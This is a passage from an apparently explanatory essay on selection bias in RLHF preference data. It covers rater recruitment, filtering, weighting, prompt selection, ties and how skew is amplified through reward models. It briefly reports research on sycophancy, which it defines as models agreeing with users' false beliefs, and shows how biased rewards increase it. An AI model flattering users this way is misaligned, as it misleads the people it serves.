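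Jabkowski and colleagues analyzed 776 European surveys from 1999 to 2020. Response rates fell over the period, but bias did not rise. This is less reassuring for AI developers than for survey researchers, because the study measured bias only in respondents' sex, which is weak evidence about bias in their opinions. All the surveys also started from random samples, whereas a vendor's workforce or a group of volunteers is not randomly selected.

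A developer who reports that 12% of users left ratings has therefore revealed little about selection bias. Raising that figure could even increase the bias, since a reminder that appeals mainly to enthusiasts would raise both the response rate and the response ratio in favor of whatever enthusiasts like. Meng advises putting much more effort into reducing bias than into raising response rates.

### From skewed judgments to a trained model

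Training carries the error forward in two steps, starting with the fitting of the reward model. Since the Bradley-Terry gap is the logarithm of the recorded odds, a response ratio of k in favor of A adds ln k to it, whatever the true win rate is. In the example, the gap should be ln(0.52 / 0.48) = 0.08 but comes out as ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41, about 0.33 too high.

The second step is reinforcement learning. If β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the reference model, which is the language model as it was before this step, the ideal solution is

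P(response) ∝ P_ref(response) × exp(reward / β),

where P_ref is the response's probability under the reference model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this standard result, though they write β for the inverse of the quantity here. For two responses to the same prompt, it gives

P(A) / P(B) = [P_ref(A) / P_ref(B)] × exp((r_A − r_B) / β).

If β is 0.1, an extra 0.33 in the gap multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(3.25), or about 26. The table gives results for other values of β when the reference model is equally likely to produce A and B. Each percentage is how often the model produces A when it produces either A or B.

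| β | A's share after training on the true 52% | A's share after training on the recorded 60% | Factor by which selection multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 60% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 69% | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 98% | 26 |
| 0.05 | 83% | over 99.9% | 670 |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. With a weaker penalty, it exaggerates the majority even when that majority accurately reflects users' preferences, so selection accounts for only part of A's 98% share at β = 0.1. Still, users who are almost evenly divided would see A nearly every time.

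These figures assume that the reward model reproduces the recorded win rate exactly, which is unlikely when most pairs get a single judgment and each response's score also depends on judgments of similar responses. They also assume that training reaches the ideal solution, which real algorithms only approximate. The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, since halving every score has the same effect as doubling β. I chose 0.1 only to make the arithmetic concrete.

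 It is an illustrative value, not a typical setting.

The size of the effect also depends on the reference model. If it produces A once for every 1,000 times it produces B, a 26-fold increase still leaves A rare. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this for any behavior that a response either shows or doesn't. Training changes the behavior's frequency most when the reference model shows it about half the time, and very little when the model almost always or almost never shows it.

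A skew toward a kind of response, such as cautious ones, is more serious than a skew toward one particular response, which would do little harm because a model rarely writes the same long text twice. If selection adds 0.33 to the score of every cautious response, the odds of a cautious response over a non-cautious one rise by the same factor of 26.

Some developers instead use the reward model for best-of-N sampling, where the language model writes several responses and they keep the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores then matters. Suppose the reference model writes cautious and bold responses equally often, and all responses of each kind get the same score. Raising caution's win rate from 52% to 60% would change nothing, because cautious responses already scored higher. Raising it from 45% to 53% would reverse the order and, with four responses to choose from, raise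 the chance of keeping a cautious one from 6% to 94%.

Experiments support the direction of these effects better than their size. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's false beliefs. They introduced bias into preference data in several ways and found that the resulting rewards often differed between responses that agreed with the user and those that didn't. These differences changed the models' behavior in every configuration tested, and their direction predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. The study examined bias in what raters prefer rather than in which raters are in the data. But a reward model receives only the recorded choices, so a skew of the same size and pattern should have the same effect whatever its cause.

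In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared skews in preference data with the preferences of reward models trained on that data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one response had list-style formatting, people chose that response 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. The researchers then rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time and collected new human judgments on 100 pairs per feature.

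The reward models' rankings differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of the pairs that tested formatting, so the models' preference for lists largely matched people's. On the jargon pairs, the rankings differed more than half the time, even though the training data was only slightly skewed. This suggests that reward models can exaggerate a small skew, but the training and test pairs were different, so comparing them doesn't measure the amplification. The tests also didn't measure the skew's effect on a trained language model. To measure the whole effect, researchers could take a dataset with few missing judgments, delete some judgments at a known response ratio, and train one language model on the full data and another on what remains.

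## Who supplies the feedback

Selection bias in preference data can start with who the raters are. In their 2024 position paper, Eckman and colleagues give the example of a cyclist who resents cars parked in bike lanes. The cyclist may be more willing than others to label photos of possible violations, and more likely to see a violation in them. For AI feedback, experience with AI may also be a source of this bias, since people who like chatbots are probably more willing to rate them.

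### Raters who already use chatbots

In September 2025, Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues recruited 500 US participants through Prolific, a platform where researchers pay people to complete online studies (*Attention to Non-Adopters*, 2025). Fewer than 5% had never used a chat model. By comparison, the researchers cite a finding that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT as of June 2025. The two questions differ, because someone who uses only Claude or Gemini counts as a user under the first but not the second.

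Newer surveys allow a closer comparison. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 44% of US adults ever used ChatGPT as of February 2026. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports from the same survey that 49% use chatbots of any kind, up from 33% in 2024. The best available comparison is therefore between 5% non-users on Prolific and about 51% among US adults. On these figures, a chatbot user was about 20 times as likely as a non-user to be among the recruits.

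The benchmark is uncertain. In a May 2026 Elon University poll, 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). That is well above Pew's share who ever use a chatbot, and three months of growth probably can't explain the whole gap. Use is also changing quickly. The share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August (Edelman, 2026, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*). But the skew on Prolific is too large to be explained by these disagreements. Even if only a quarter of adults had never used a chatbot, users would still be about six times as likely as non-users to be among the recruits.

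How much this matters depends on how differently the two groups judge. The bias in a win rate is

(non-users' share of the population − their share of the raters) × (users' win rate − non-users' win rate).

If the groups' judgments of a pair of responses differed by 10 points, shares of 51% and 5% would produce a bias of 4.6 points. Zhou and colleagues did not measure this difference, but they asked 230 people on Prolific which tasks mattered most to them. People who rarely or never used chat models were over four times as likely as regular users to put physical tasks among their top three, and 60% more likely to put caregiving there. They were also more likely to be women, to live in rural areas and to have less education. The differences in tasks are indirect evidence that the groups also value somewhat different qualities in an answer.

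The survey found smaller differences by age. The age gap is large in the general population, where Pew Research Center finds that 61% of adults under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those 65 and over. Older people who join Prolific are probably unusually comfortable with computers, so they may not represent other people their age well.

### People who like AI may be more willing to take part

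Attitudes toward AI may affect participation even among people who already do paid online work. *Hybrid Panels* (Romberg, Gummer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,201 German members of Prolific in June 2026 and asked whether they would join a "hybrid panel", a group that answers surveys repeatedly while an AI model helps them or answers some questions in their place. About 69% said they probably would. Their average score on a 12-question scale of attitudes toward AI was 3.63, compared with 3.13 among those who said they probably wouldn't.

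The reported test statistic implies that this gap is substantial, at about 0.6 standard deviations. If everyone who was willing joined and nobody else did, the panel's average attitude would be 0.31 × 0.50 ≈ 0.16 points more favorable than the average among everyone surveyed. Willing people were also more often male and further to the right politically, but Romberg and colleagues found no difference in education, so a researcher who checked only education would have missed these differences.

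The study measured stated willingness rather than actual refusals, and everyone in it had already joined Prolific. Joining a hybrid panel also requires more than comparing two responses, because participants must accept that the AI may answer for them. Someone who dislikes that idea might be happy to rate a chatbot. Still, the result is a good reason for developers to ask raters a few extra questions about their attitudes toward AI. Developers could use the answers for weighting only if a survey of the target population included the same questions.

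### How much preferences differ between groups

Several open datasets include raters' traits. The table compares three of them with HH, an older dataset from Anthropic. The figures in the first three rows come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset. The HUMAINE figures come from *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026).

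| Dataset | Raters | Judgments | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH (2022) | 115 | 169,352 comparisons | None |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 27,172 comparisons | Age, gender and ethnicity for 473 raters in the US and UK |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | Age, gender and ethnicity for 2,215 raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| HUMAINE (2026) | 23,404 | 119,890 judgments on five criteria | US and UK only; age, ethnicity and politics, with weights from census data |

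HH averages nearly 1,500 comparisons per rater, so one person's tastes can noticeably affect it. In PRISM, the median rater supplied 19.

HUMAINE gives the clearest evidence that demographic groups prefer different models. Petrova and colleagues ranked 28 models by having each participant chat with two anonymous models at once, on a topic of the participant's choosing, and judge which was better. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth for the same age groups.

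Ranks exaggerate small differences when models are nearly tied, as many of the lower-ranked ones were. But this affects all three kinds of group, and the groups were of similar size, so the larger figure for age probably reflects a real difference. Petrova and colleagues did not balance participants by gender or education. Prolific, which employs all three authors, supplied the participants, so the dataset probably shares Prolific's shortage of people who don't use chatbots.

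Country seems to matter less than one might expect, at least for some preferences. Zhang and colleagues had YouGov survey 15,000 people in five countries, with samples representative on several traits. For each everyday prompt, people chose among four responses. One was the default response from Meta's Llama model, and the researchers selected the other three to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Among people who chose one of those three, values varied widely within every country but little between countries.

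However, that analysis excludes everyone who picked the default response. Americans picked it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, with people in Italy, France and Brazil in between. Some of the difference may reflect the quality of the model's Hindi rather than taste. Either way, a developer who collected judgments only from Americans would have overestimated how well the default response suited Indians.

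Other judgments hardly vary with raters' recorded traits. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments on which of two actions an assistant should take, mostly from people in the US and UK. Support for actions showing a given behavioral trait was consistent across all the demographic groups recorded. This suggests that neither a skew in those demographics nor weighting by them would have changed the results much. If the raters were unrepresentative in some other way, the correction would have to use a different rater trait.

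### Screening raters for agreement

A screening test like OpenAI's, with its 75% cutoff for agreement with researchers, can select for opinions even when its purpose is to select for care. Suppose such a test has 20 items, most of them uncontroversial. Candidates who share the researchers' outlook agree with them on each item with probability 85%. Equally careful candidates with a different outlook agree with probability 65%, because they part ways on the contested items. To pass, a candidate must match the researchers on at least 15 items. About 93% of the first group pass and 25% of the second. If the two groups apply in equal numbers, 79% of those who pass share the researchers' outlook. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the items as independent.)

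OpenAI found little difference between its screened and unscreened raters, but this comparison is a weak test for selection bias. InstructGPT followed instructions so much better than GPT-3 that careful people of almost any outlook would notice. Screening could matter more when both responses are good and differ in tone or caution.

Not every developer screens this way. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI companies disclose, quotes Anthropic's 2022 paper as stating that the company did not filter workers on agreement or other direct measures of quality. Instead, Anthropic chose the most prolific workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. This avoids selecting directly on workers' judgments but favors people with a lot of time for such work.

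Companies used to publish more about their raters. Anthropic's 2022 paper reported that 68% of its raters were White, about 80% were 45 or younger and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree. DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which introduced the chatbot Sparrow, has tables of its raters' age, gender, ethnicity, income, sexual orientation and education. All of them lived in the UK, 81% were White and only 12% were 55 or older. *Decoding Alignment* finds that Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 give only a general statement that the company works with several data work platforms, which engage and manage the workers. That isn't enough information for outsiders to compare the raters with any population.

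Survey firms have a model for better disclosure in the Transparency Initiative, which the American Association for Public Opinion Research launched in 2014 (Eckman et al.). Members agree to publish how they recruited and weighted their samples. Polling firms that joined have been more accurate than those that didn't, although this may be because careful firms are more willing to disclose their methods.

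### Removing inconsistent raters

Filters applied after the work is done raise a similar problem. Ghafouri and colleagues filtered data from PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Their filter flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm, and it did not remove opinions at random. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the other half. The paper's abstract presents a figure of about 13 points as the effect of filtering, but the results section gives it as the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the average by about half that gap.

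There are two explanations for why inconsistent raters appeared more permissive. The first is carelessness. Someone who clicks at random on a scale from 0 to 100 averages 50, so if careful people rate most prompts above 50, careless ones will look permissive without holding permissive views. In that case the filter removes noise. There is some evidence of noise, since one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

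The second explanation is that the filter removes a viewpoint. Some measures of consistency penalize people with moderate views, because the scale leaves them more room to vary. Suppose two raters are equally careful, and their ratings are off by up to 15 points either way. One thinks a set of similar prompts deserves 100, the top of the scale, so her ratings range from 85 to 100. The other thinks the same prompts deserve 60, so his range from 45 to 75. His ratings can differ by 30 points and hers by only 15. A filter that ignores this will remove raters like him more often, and the average of the remaining ratings will rise.

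Ghafouri and colleagues also found that raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. They conclude that developers can't easily screen out inconsistent people in advance. The finding also implies that the filter would hardly change the recorded makeup of the sample, so comparing demographics before and after would not reveal a shift in the judgments. This is nonignorable selection, at least if the removed ratings expressed real views.

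When raters compare pairs of responses, developers can partly test whether the people a filter removes are careless or actually disagree, because random clicking can't push a win rate past 50%. Suppose the raters who pass the filter prefer response A 70% of the time. If the removed raters prefer it 55% of the time, they may have the same preferences but sometimes click at random. If they prefer it 35% of the time, and there are enough of them to rule out chance, random clicking can't be the whole explanation. They may hold a different view, or share a habit such as always picking the shorter answer. Developers can also check items with an obvious right answer, such as pairs in which only one response addresses the question. Removed raters who do well on those but differ from the remaining raters on contested pairs are probably expressing an opinion.

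Unlike with most sources of selection bias, a developer that filters out judgments still has them, so it can compute every result with and without them. Reporting the share removed also helps, because removing a share m of the judgments can't change a win rate by more than m. HUMAINE used an AI model to warn participants who wrote very short or repetitive messages, and excluded those who received three warnings. This affected less than 1.6% of the sample, so even if everyone excluded had strong and unusual preferences, the effect on the overall figures would be small. It is still unclear whether removing inconsistent raters improves reward models, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

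### Measuring imbalance with the R-indicator

Developers who know their raters' traits can compare them with a benchmark one trait at a time, as with chatbot use above. Survey statisticians also use a single number, the R-indicator, to summarize how unevenly people with different recorded traits take part. They first estimate each person's response propensity, the probability that someone with those traits is in the data. If S is the standard deviation of these propensities across the target population, then

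R = 1 − 2S.

If everyone has the same propensity to respond, S is 0 and R is 1. The lowest possible value of R is 0, which occurs when half the population always responds and the other half never does.

In the earlier table of programmers and others, the propensities are 0.8 for programmers and 0.2 for everyone else, so S is 0.3 and R is 0.4, which indicates a severe imbalance. The standard deviation also limits the error that the recorded traits can cause, because a covariance can't exceed the product of two standard deviations:

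largest error = (S / average propensity) × σ_Y = (0.3 / 0.5) × 0.49 ≈ 0.29.

The actual error in the missing-at-random case was 12 points, well inside this limit of 29.

But R is also 0.4 when judgments are missing not at random, a case that weighting did not fully correct. R is calculated only from traits and participation, so it does not measure selection that depends on the judgment itself. Recording fewer traits can also raise R. An analyst who recorded none would assign everyone the same propensity and get a perfect R of 1.

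The R-indicator is also hard to use with preference data when raters are a tiny part of the target population, because every propensity is close to zero and so is S. Suppose half of a population uses chatbots, and 20 in every million users become raters, compared with 1 in every million non-users. Then R is 0.99998, even though users are twenty times as likely to become raters. Dividing S by the average propensity solves this. The ratio is 0.9 in this example and would be 0 if the propensities were equal. The R-indicator is better suited to a single stage of collection where the developer has data on everyone invited and a sizable share respond, such as when 10,000 users are invited to complete a task.

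### When weighting works

Eckman and colleagues describe three ways to break the link between who takes part and what they say. Developers can recruit a more varied group, reduce the influence of raters' traits through training and clearer examples, or weight the results. The second defeats the purpose if developers want to know what people actually prefer. Weighting is the cheapest and can work very well, but only if the weights are based on the right traits.

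In an invented example, chatbot users prefer response A 70% of the time and non-users 40%, regardless of age. Half of adults use chatbots, so response A's true win rate among adults is 55%. Of the developer's 1,000 raters, 950 use chatbots.

| | Target population | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 80% |
| Chatbot users among those under 50 | 65% | 95% |
| Chatbot users among those 50 and over | 35% | 95% |
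| Win rate of A | 55% | 68.5% |
| Win rate of A after weighting by chatbot use | | 55% |
| Win rate of A after weighting by age | | 68.5% |

To weight by chatbot use, the developer divides each group's share of the population by its share of the raters. Users get a weight of 50/95 ≈ 0.53 and non-users a weight of 50/5 = 10. The weighted win rate is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%, which matches the true win rate in the population.

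Now suppose the developer recorded only age. Giving older raters more weight makes the sample match the population's age distribution exactly. But 95% of raters in both age groups use chatbots, so the win rate is 68.5% in both, and no choice of age weights can change it. The full 13.5-point error remains. The developer might even take the unchanged estimate as a sign that it is robust.

In the successful version, the 50 non-users make up half of the estimate, so chance differences among them affect it a great deal. The usual formula for the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), gives about 190 for these 1,000 raters.

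Weighting also requires an accurate benchmark. If the developer believed that 65% of adults used chatbots, as the Elon poll might suggest, the weighted win rate would be 59.5%. The few non-users in the sample must also resemble non-users outside it. Zhou and colleagues interviewed non-adopters, including some who struggled to type or submit documents online, and such people are unlikely to earn money on Prolific. If the non-users in the sample preferred response A 60% of the time because they were more comfortable with computers than other non-users, the weighted figure would be 65%, still 10 points too high. Weighting cannot correct for the absence of non-users in ratings that users volunteer, because there are no non-user ratings to weight.

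The traits recorded for raters may also be wrong. Eckman and colleagues cite evidence that some online workers give false answers to demographic questions to protect their privacy. HUMAINE's weights adjust for age, ethnicity and politics, which would help correct for chatbot experience only to the extent that those traits predict it among Prolific's members.

### Training on copied judgments

Weights can correct a reported percentage, but a developer also needs to correct the model it trains. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests a simple way to do this. Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR) copies the judgments of underrepresented raters until the training data match the population.

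A simulation of PAIR used a population with equal numbers of two types of people, one less likely than average to call a tweet offensive and the other more likely. In one skewed dataset, each tweet had six judgments from the less sensitive type and three from the more sensitive type. Dividing population shares by sample shares gives weights of 0.75 and 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so PAIR keeps the six judgments from the less sensitive type and adds one copy of each of the other three. Each tweet then has six judgments from each type.

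The researchers trained a small text classifier on 2,000 tweets from each version of the data and tested it on other tweets. They measured calibration, meaning how close the classifier's predicted probability was to the share of people who called the tweet offensive. Training on skewed data made calibration worse, and the effect grew as the two types differed more. With PAIR, calibration was about as good as with representative data. Accuracy on the yes-or-no question barely changed in any version, probably because a shift in probability such as 80% to 70% leaves the answer the same.

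The results for hate speech were weaker. Only about 17% of the original judgments identified hate speech, and PAIR did not improve calibration across all tweets. However, it showed signs of helping on tweets where 40% to 60% of people saw hate speech. This is encouraging for preference data, because the choice of raters matters most in contested cases. The gain in calibration is also relevant to reward models, because reinforcement learning uses the size of the gap between two scores as well as their order.

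However, the study did not test PAIR on comparisons of AI responses, and its raters were simulated. The researchers knew each rater's type, and only type made the sample unrepresentative. The experiment therefore shows that the effect of weighting can carry through to a trained model when the method's main assumption holds. It provides no evidence on whether developers record the right traits.

Copying also magnifies individual mistakes. In the example with 950 users and 50 non-users, PAIR would add 18 copies of every non-user's judgment, so one careless click would count 19 times. Rounding can also erase small differences between weights. Weights of 1 and 1.4 both round to 1, so PAIR would copy nothing unless the developer first multiplied them by a larger number, such as 5.

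In preference data, correcting the mix of raters can also change the mix of prompts. Both types of people judged the same tweets in Eckman and Ma's simulation, but HUMAINE participants choose their own topics, so copying an older participant's judgment would also copy the prompt. That may be desirable if the developer wants the data to represent older people's questions as well as their tastes. But if the data already has the right mix of prompts, correcting the mix of raters would distort that mix.

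## Which prompts and responses get compared

Even a representative group of raters will give skewed results if they judge an unrepresentative set of prompts. Developers select prompts and responses deliberately, usually for good reasons. An analyst can sometimes correct for this selection afterward, but not when it leaves whole topics without any judgments, as some common filters do.

### Two documented pipelines

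*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA collected from more than 6,400 raters. An earlier paper by much of the same team, *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), gives more detail about the prompts. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains how Meta trains the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

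| Stage | NVIDIA | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Two public collections of ChatGPT conversations, ShareGPT and WildChat | Conversations with internal testers and with the public |
| Privacy and safety | Automatic and manual filters, then flags from raters | Automatic filters |
| Quotas | For general and science prompts, equal sampling from about 4,400 topics, with extra complex prompts | At least 10% opening messages, and at most 3% from any one character |
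| Responses | Two of 17 models for each prompt | Models from a pool, or rewritten responses |

NVIDIA's quotas increase variety but greatly change the mix of prompts. If one topic has 20 prompts and another has 2,000, sampling the topics equally makes each prompt on the smaller topic 100 times as likely to be selected. Before sampling, NVIDIA removed general and science prompts that were shorter than 10 characters, required code or another language, or mentioned ChatGPT. Code and other languages had their own parts of the dataset.

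Raters could then reject a prompt by choosing any of about a dozen flags listed in their instructions, which ended the task without a judgment. The flags cover personal information, unsafe content, requests for song lyrics, events after July 2024, and advice on medical, legal, financial or insurance matters. The instructions give the example of a person asking what to do about feeling suicidal. The Manila nurse's question about combining two medicines would also get a flag, so her preference for the more cautious answer could not enter this dataset even if she were a rater.

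The choice of responses matters too. NVIDIA used models that were popular in August 2024 and whose licenses allowed commercial use, so its raters never judged a response from ChatGPT or Claude. Lambert notes that developers prefer to collect comparisons of responses from their current family of models, because different models write differently. Meta filtered out pairs based on how much the two responses differed in features such as length and number of emojis, to keep its reward model from learning superficial habits. This filtering is sensible, but it leaves less evidence about whether people would like a much shorter answer.

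Meta's results suggest that reward models don't transfer well to new comparisons. One model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with raters on 72.5% of that month's batch but only 57.2% of the next batch. Guessing would give 50%. Meta kept its instructions to raters largely the same, so changes in the prompts and responses may explain much of the drop. The model may also have memorized some of the batch it trained on.

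### How filters change the mix

Removing near-duplicate prompts is a standard step. *RMGAP* (2026), a test set for reward models, represents each prompt as a list of numbers, groups prompts with similar lists, and keeps one from each group, so a question that 10,000 people asked counts once. A developer that records the size of each group can restore the original proportions by weighting each remaining prompt by that size, but only if the prompts in a group would get similar judgments. Similarly worded prompts may not. People might want more caution in an answer about whether ibuprofen is safe with alcohol than in one about whether it is safe with warfarin, a blood thinner, or the reverse.

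Filters can also remove prompts unintentionally. To keep only English prompts, *RMGAP* allows only unaccented Latin letters, basic punctuation and some scientific symbols. Taken literally, this rule rejects any prompt containing the word "café", an emoji, or the curly apostrophes that many phones and word processors insert automatically. The filter could therefore select prompts partly by the device people use, which few analysts would think to check.

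Length limits have a similar effect. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a public preference dataset, but removes comparisons in which either text is longer than 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). This removes only 6% of the comparisons, leaving 9,846 of 10,461, but the remaining data contains no direct evidence of how raters judge texts over the limit.

Developers often want hard prompts because models learn little from easy ones. Meta found that choosing the prompts whose responses get the lowest reward scores, a common way to find hard ones, overrepresented role-play and romantic conversations by a factor of four. Long conversations got lower scores regardless of difficulty, so the method selected them even when they were easy. Nie and colleagues now favor prompts whose responses get widely varying scores. They used these methods to choose prompts for reinforcement learning, but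 a developer choosing prompts for raters could make the same mistake.

### What weighting can undo

Whether an analyst can correct for selection depends on how likely each kind of prompt was to reach a rater. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 100,000 prompts, and raters choose between a cautious response and a direct one.

| Topic | Prompts received | Chance of selection | Judgments | Judgments for the cautious response |
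|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 60,000 | 1% | 600 | 240 (40%) |
| Coding | 30,000 | 4% | 1,200 | 720 (60%) |
| Health | 10,000 | 0% | 0 | Unknown |

The recorded win rate for cautious responses is 960 out of 1,800, or 53%. Since the developer set the selection probabilities, it can correct for the extra coding prompts. Each everyday judgment represents 1/0.01 = 100 prompts, and each coding judgment represents 1/0.04 = 25. The weighted win rate is

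(240 × 100 + 720 × 25) / (600 × 100 + 1,200 × 25) = 42,000 / 90,000 ≈ 47%.

So direct responses win on these two topics, although the unweighted data suggested the opposite.

Weighting can't do anything about health questions, because there are no judgments to weight. This is a failure of positivity, the condition that every kind of prompt in the target population has some chance of entering the data:

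P(R = 1 | X = x) > 0 for every x that occurs in the target population.

The win rate of cautious responses over all traffic could be anywhere from 42%, if they would win none of the health comparisons, to 52%, if they would win all of them. We therefore can't tell from the data which kind of response wins more often overall, and the data contain no direct evidence about health questions. A reward model trained on these data will still score answers about medicines, based on what raters preferred on other topics. If raters preferred direct answers to everyday questions, the model may give a higher score to the more direct answer about a drug interaction.

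Positivity also has to hold for pairs of responses. A dataset can include many health questions and still have no comparisons between a refusal and a full answer.

In other cases, every prompt has some chance of selection, but nobody knows how large it is. For example, users chose which conversations to share on ShareGPT and may have favored ones that impressed or amused them. A developer with its own logs could compare the topics of shared conversations with those of all conversations, then weight the shared ones to match. This would fully correct the bias only if sharing did not depend on users' preferences within each topic.

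In active learning, an algorithm selects items for people to label, with known probabilities, to learn as much as possible within a budget. In *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm decides for each item whether to buy a correct answer, a cheaper comparison of two AI-generated answers, or nothing. It calculates the probability of each option from features recorded for every item, so selection is ignorable by design. The paper's test on real data used existing human ratings of the politeness of online requests and derived the comparisons from those ratings, so it couldn't show what happens when raters decline.

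A strict cutoff, such as labeling only the 1,000 prompts with the most varied reward scores, would violate positivity because every other prompt would have no chance of selection. Frauen and colleagues avoid this by giving every prompt and pair of models a minimum probability of selection, while favoring those where people are likely to disagree. In simulations, this rule had about 8% less error than random selection on one measure, a difference well within the margin of error. On that evidence, a developer that selects some of its prompts at random loses little efficiency.

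The developer's probabilities cover only the selection of prompts, and raters may then skip some of them. If the developer selects 4% of coding prompts and raters skip 30% of those, a coding prompt has a 2.8% chance of being judged. The developer can measure the skip rate for each topic, but not whether raters who skipped would have judged differently from those who didn't.

### Ties, skips and discarded verdicts

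If a developer wants to know which of two responses people would pick, a tie is a missing judgment, just like a skip or an answer of "cannot judge", even though it is a real answer to the question of how the two compare. Many developers discard all three. NVIDIA keeps ties in its published data but doesn't train its reward models on them, and *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) drops tied pairs from a dataset based on Reddit votes.

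Draws are common and don't occur at random. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three datasets from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models and may declare a draw. Between 30% and 40% of the comparisons were draws. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the prompts an AI model rated easiest, and 1.35 times as likely on those it rated most objective. They were almost equally likely whether the two models were ranked close together or far apart.

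In this invented example, raters receive 500 easy prompts and 500 hard ones.

| | Prefer A | Prefer B | Tie, skip or cannot judge | A's share of clear choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 105 | 45 | 350 | 70% |
| Hard prompts | 160 | 240 | 100 | 40% |
| All prompts | 265 | 285 | 450 | 48% |

If the developer discards the 450 missing judgments, model A loses, with a win rate of 48%. But only 150 of the 550 remaining judgments are on easy prompts. Giving the two kinds of prompt equal weight, as in the original sample, raises A's win rate to 55%. This assumes that raters who didn't choose would have split like those who did. Without that assumption, A's win rate could be anywhere from 27% to 72%.

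The gap between easy and hard prompts in this example is deliberately large. If the missing judgments were all ties, made up 37% of the total, and were 1.37 times as common on easy prompts, discarding them would cause an error of only about 1.4 points. The larger risk is that raters who declare a tie have different preferences from other raters on the same prompt. Weighting by difficulty would not fix that.

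There is also a good argument for ignoring draws when ranking models. Tang and colleagues found that rating systems predicted the results of later comparisons, including draws, slightly better if they didn't update the models' ratings after a draw. The relative gain averaged 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system. Rating systems normally treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good, when it may show only that the question was easy. But better predictions don't show that people who declared a draw would have split like everyone else if they'd had to pick a winner.

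Removing the tie option doesn't solve the problem, because some forced choices will be noise. Lambert notes that scales with an even number of options force raters to choose, and Ghafouri and colleagues cite sixty years of behavioral research in which people gave answers without holding real opinions. It is better to record ties, skips and "both bad" separately and let the analyst decide how to treat each.

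Some rules discard clear judgments as well. NVIDIA removes a comparison if any of its three to five raters says that neither response is valid. Suppose each rater has a 5% chance of saying so on an easy prompt and a 20% chance on a hard one, where current models do worst. With three independent raters, the rule removes 14% of easy comparisons and 49% of hard ones. If the dataset began with equal numbers of each, only 37% of the remaining comparisons would be on hard prompts.

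NVIDIA also keeps only the three judgments that agree most, and drops the comparison if those three differ too much. If three of five raters say B is better and two say A is better, the dataset records a clear win for B. But if there are only three raters and they split two to one, NVIDIA drops the comparison unless all three preferences are slight. In that case it counts as a tie, which NVIDIA publishes but doesn't use for training. The rule may remove careless mistakes, but it also removes contested comparisons, where the choice of raters matters most.

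An experiment at Meta casts some doubt on the benefit of keeping only the pairs that raters agree on. Nie and colleagues had three raters judge each pair, then trained one reward model only on unanimous pairs and another on all pairs, labeling each with the choice of one randomly picked rater. On a test set of unanimous pairs, both models picked the preferred response about 71% of the time. The raters judged how engaging a response was, which is very subjective, and agreement may matter more for factual questions.

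### Lessons from song ratings

Services that recommend songs or films have long had the same problem, because people choose which items to rate. The most direct way to measure the resulting bias is to have the same people rate randomly assigned items. Marlin and colleagues did this with Yahoo's radio listeners and found that the ordinary ratings greatly overestimated how much listeners liked a typical song. However, listeners still chose whether to take part in the study.

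Raters who, like those listeners, respond more often when they feel strongly could reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose 60% of users mildly prefer response A, while 40% strongly prefer B because A annoys them. For illustration, suppose 37% of the first group and 78% of the second give a judgment, which are the shares of listeners who said they very often rate songs they feel neutral about and songs they hate. A's recorded win rate is then

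0.60 × 0.37 / (0.60 × 0.37 + 0.40 × 0.78) ≈ 42%.

Response A loses in the data although most users prefer it. Weighting by topic would not correct this, since everyone saw the same prompt. Ratings that users volunteer in a deployed chatbot are especially likely to have this problem. A platform could measure the error by asking randomly selected users to judge randomly selected pairs, as the radio service did with songs.

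### What a nonparametric method assumes

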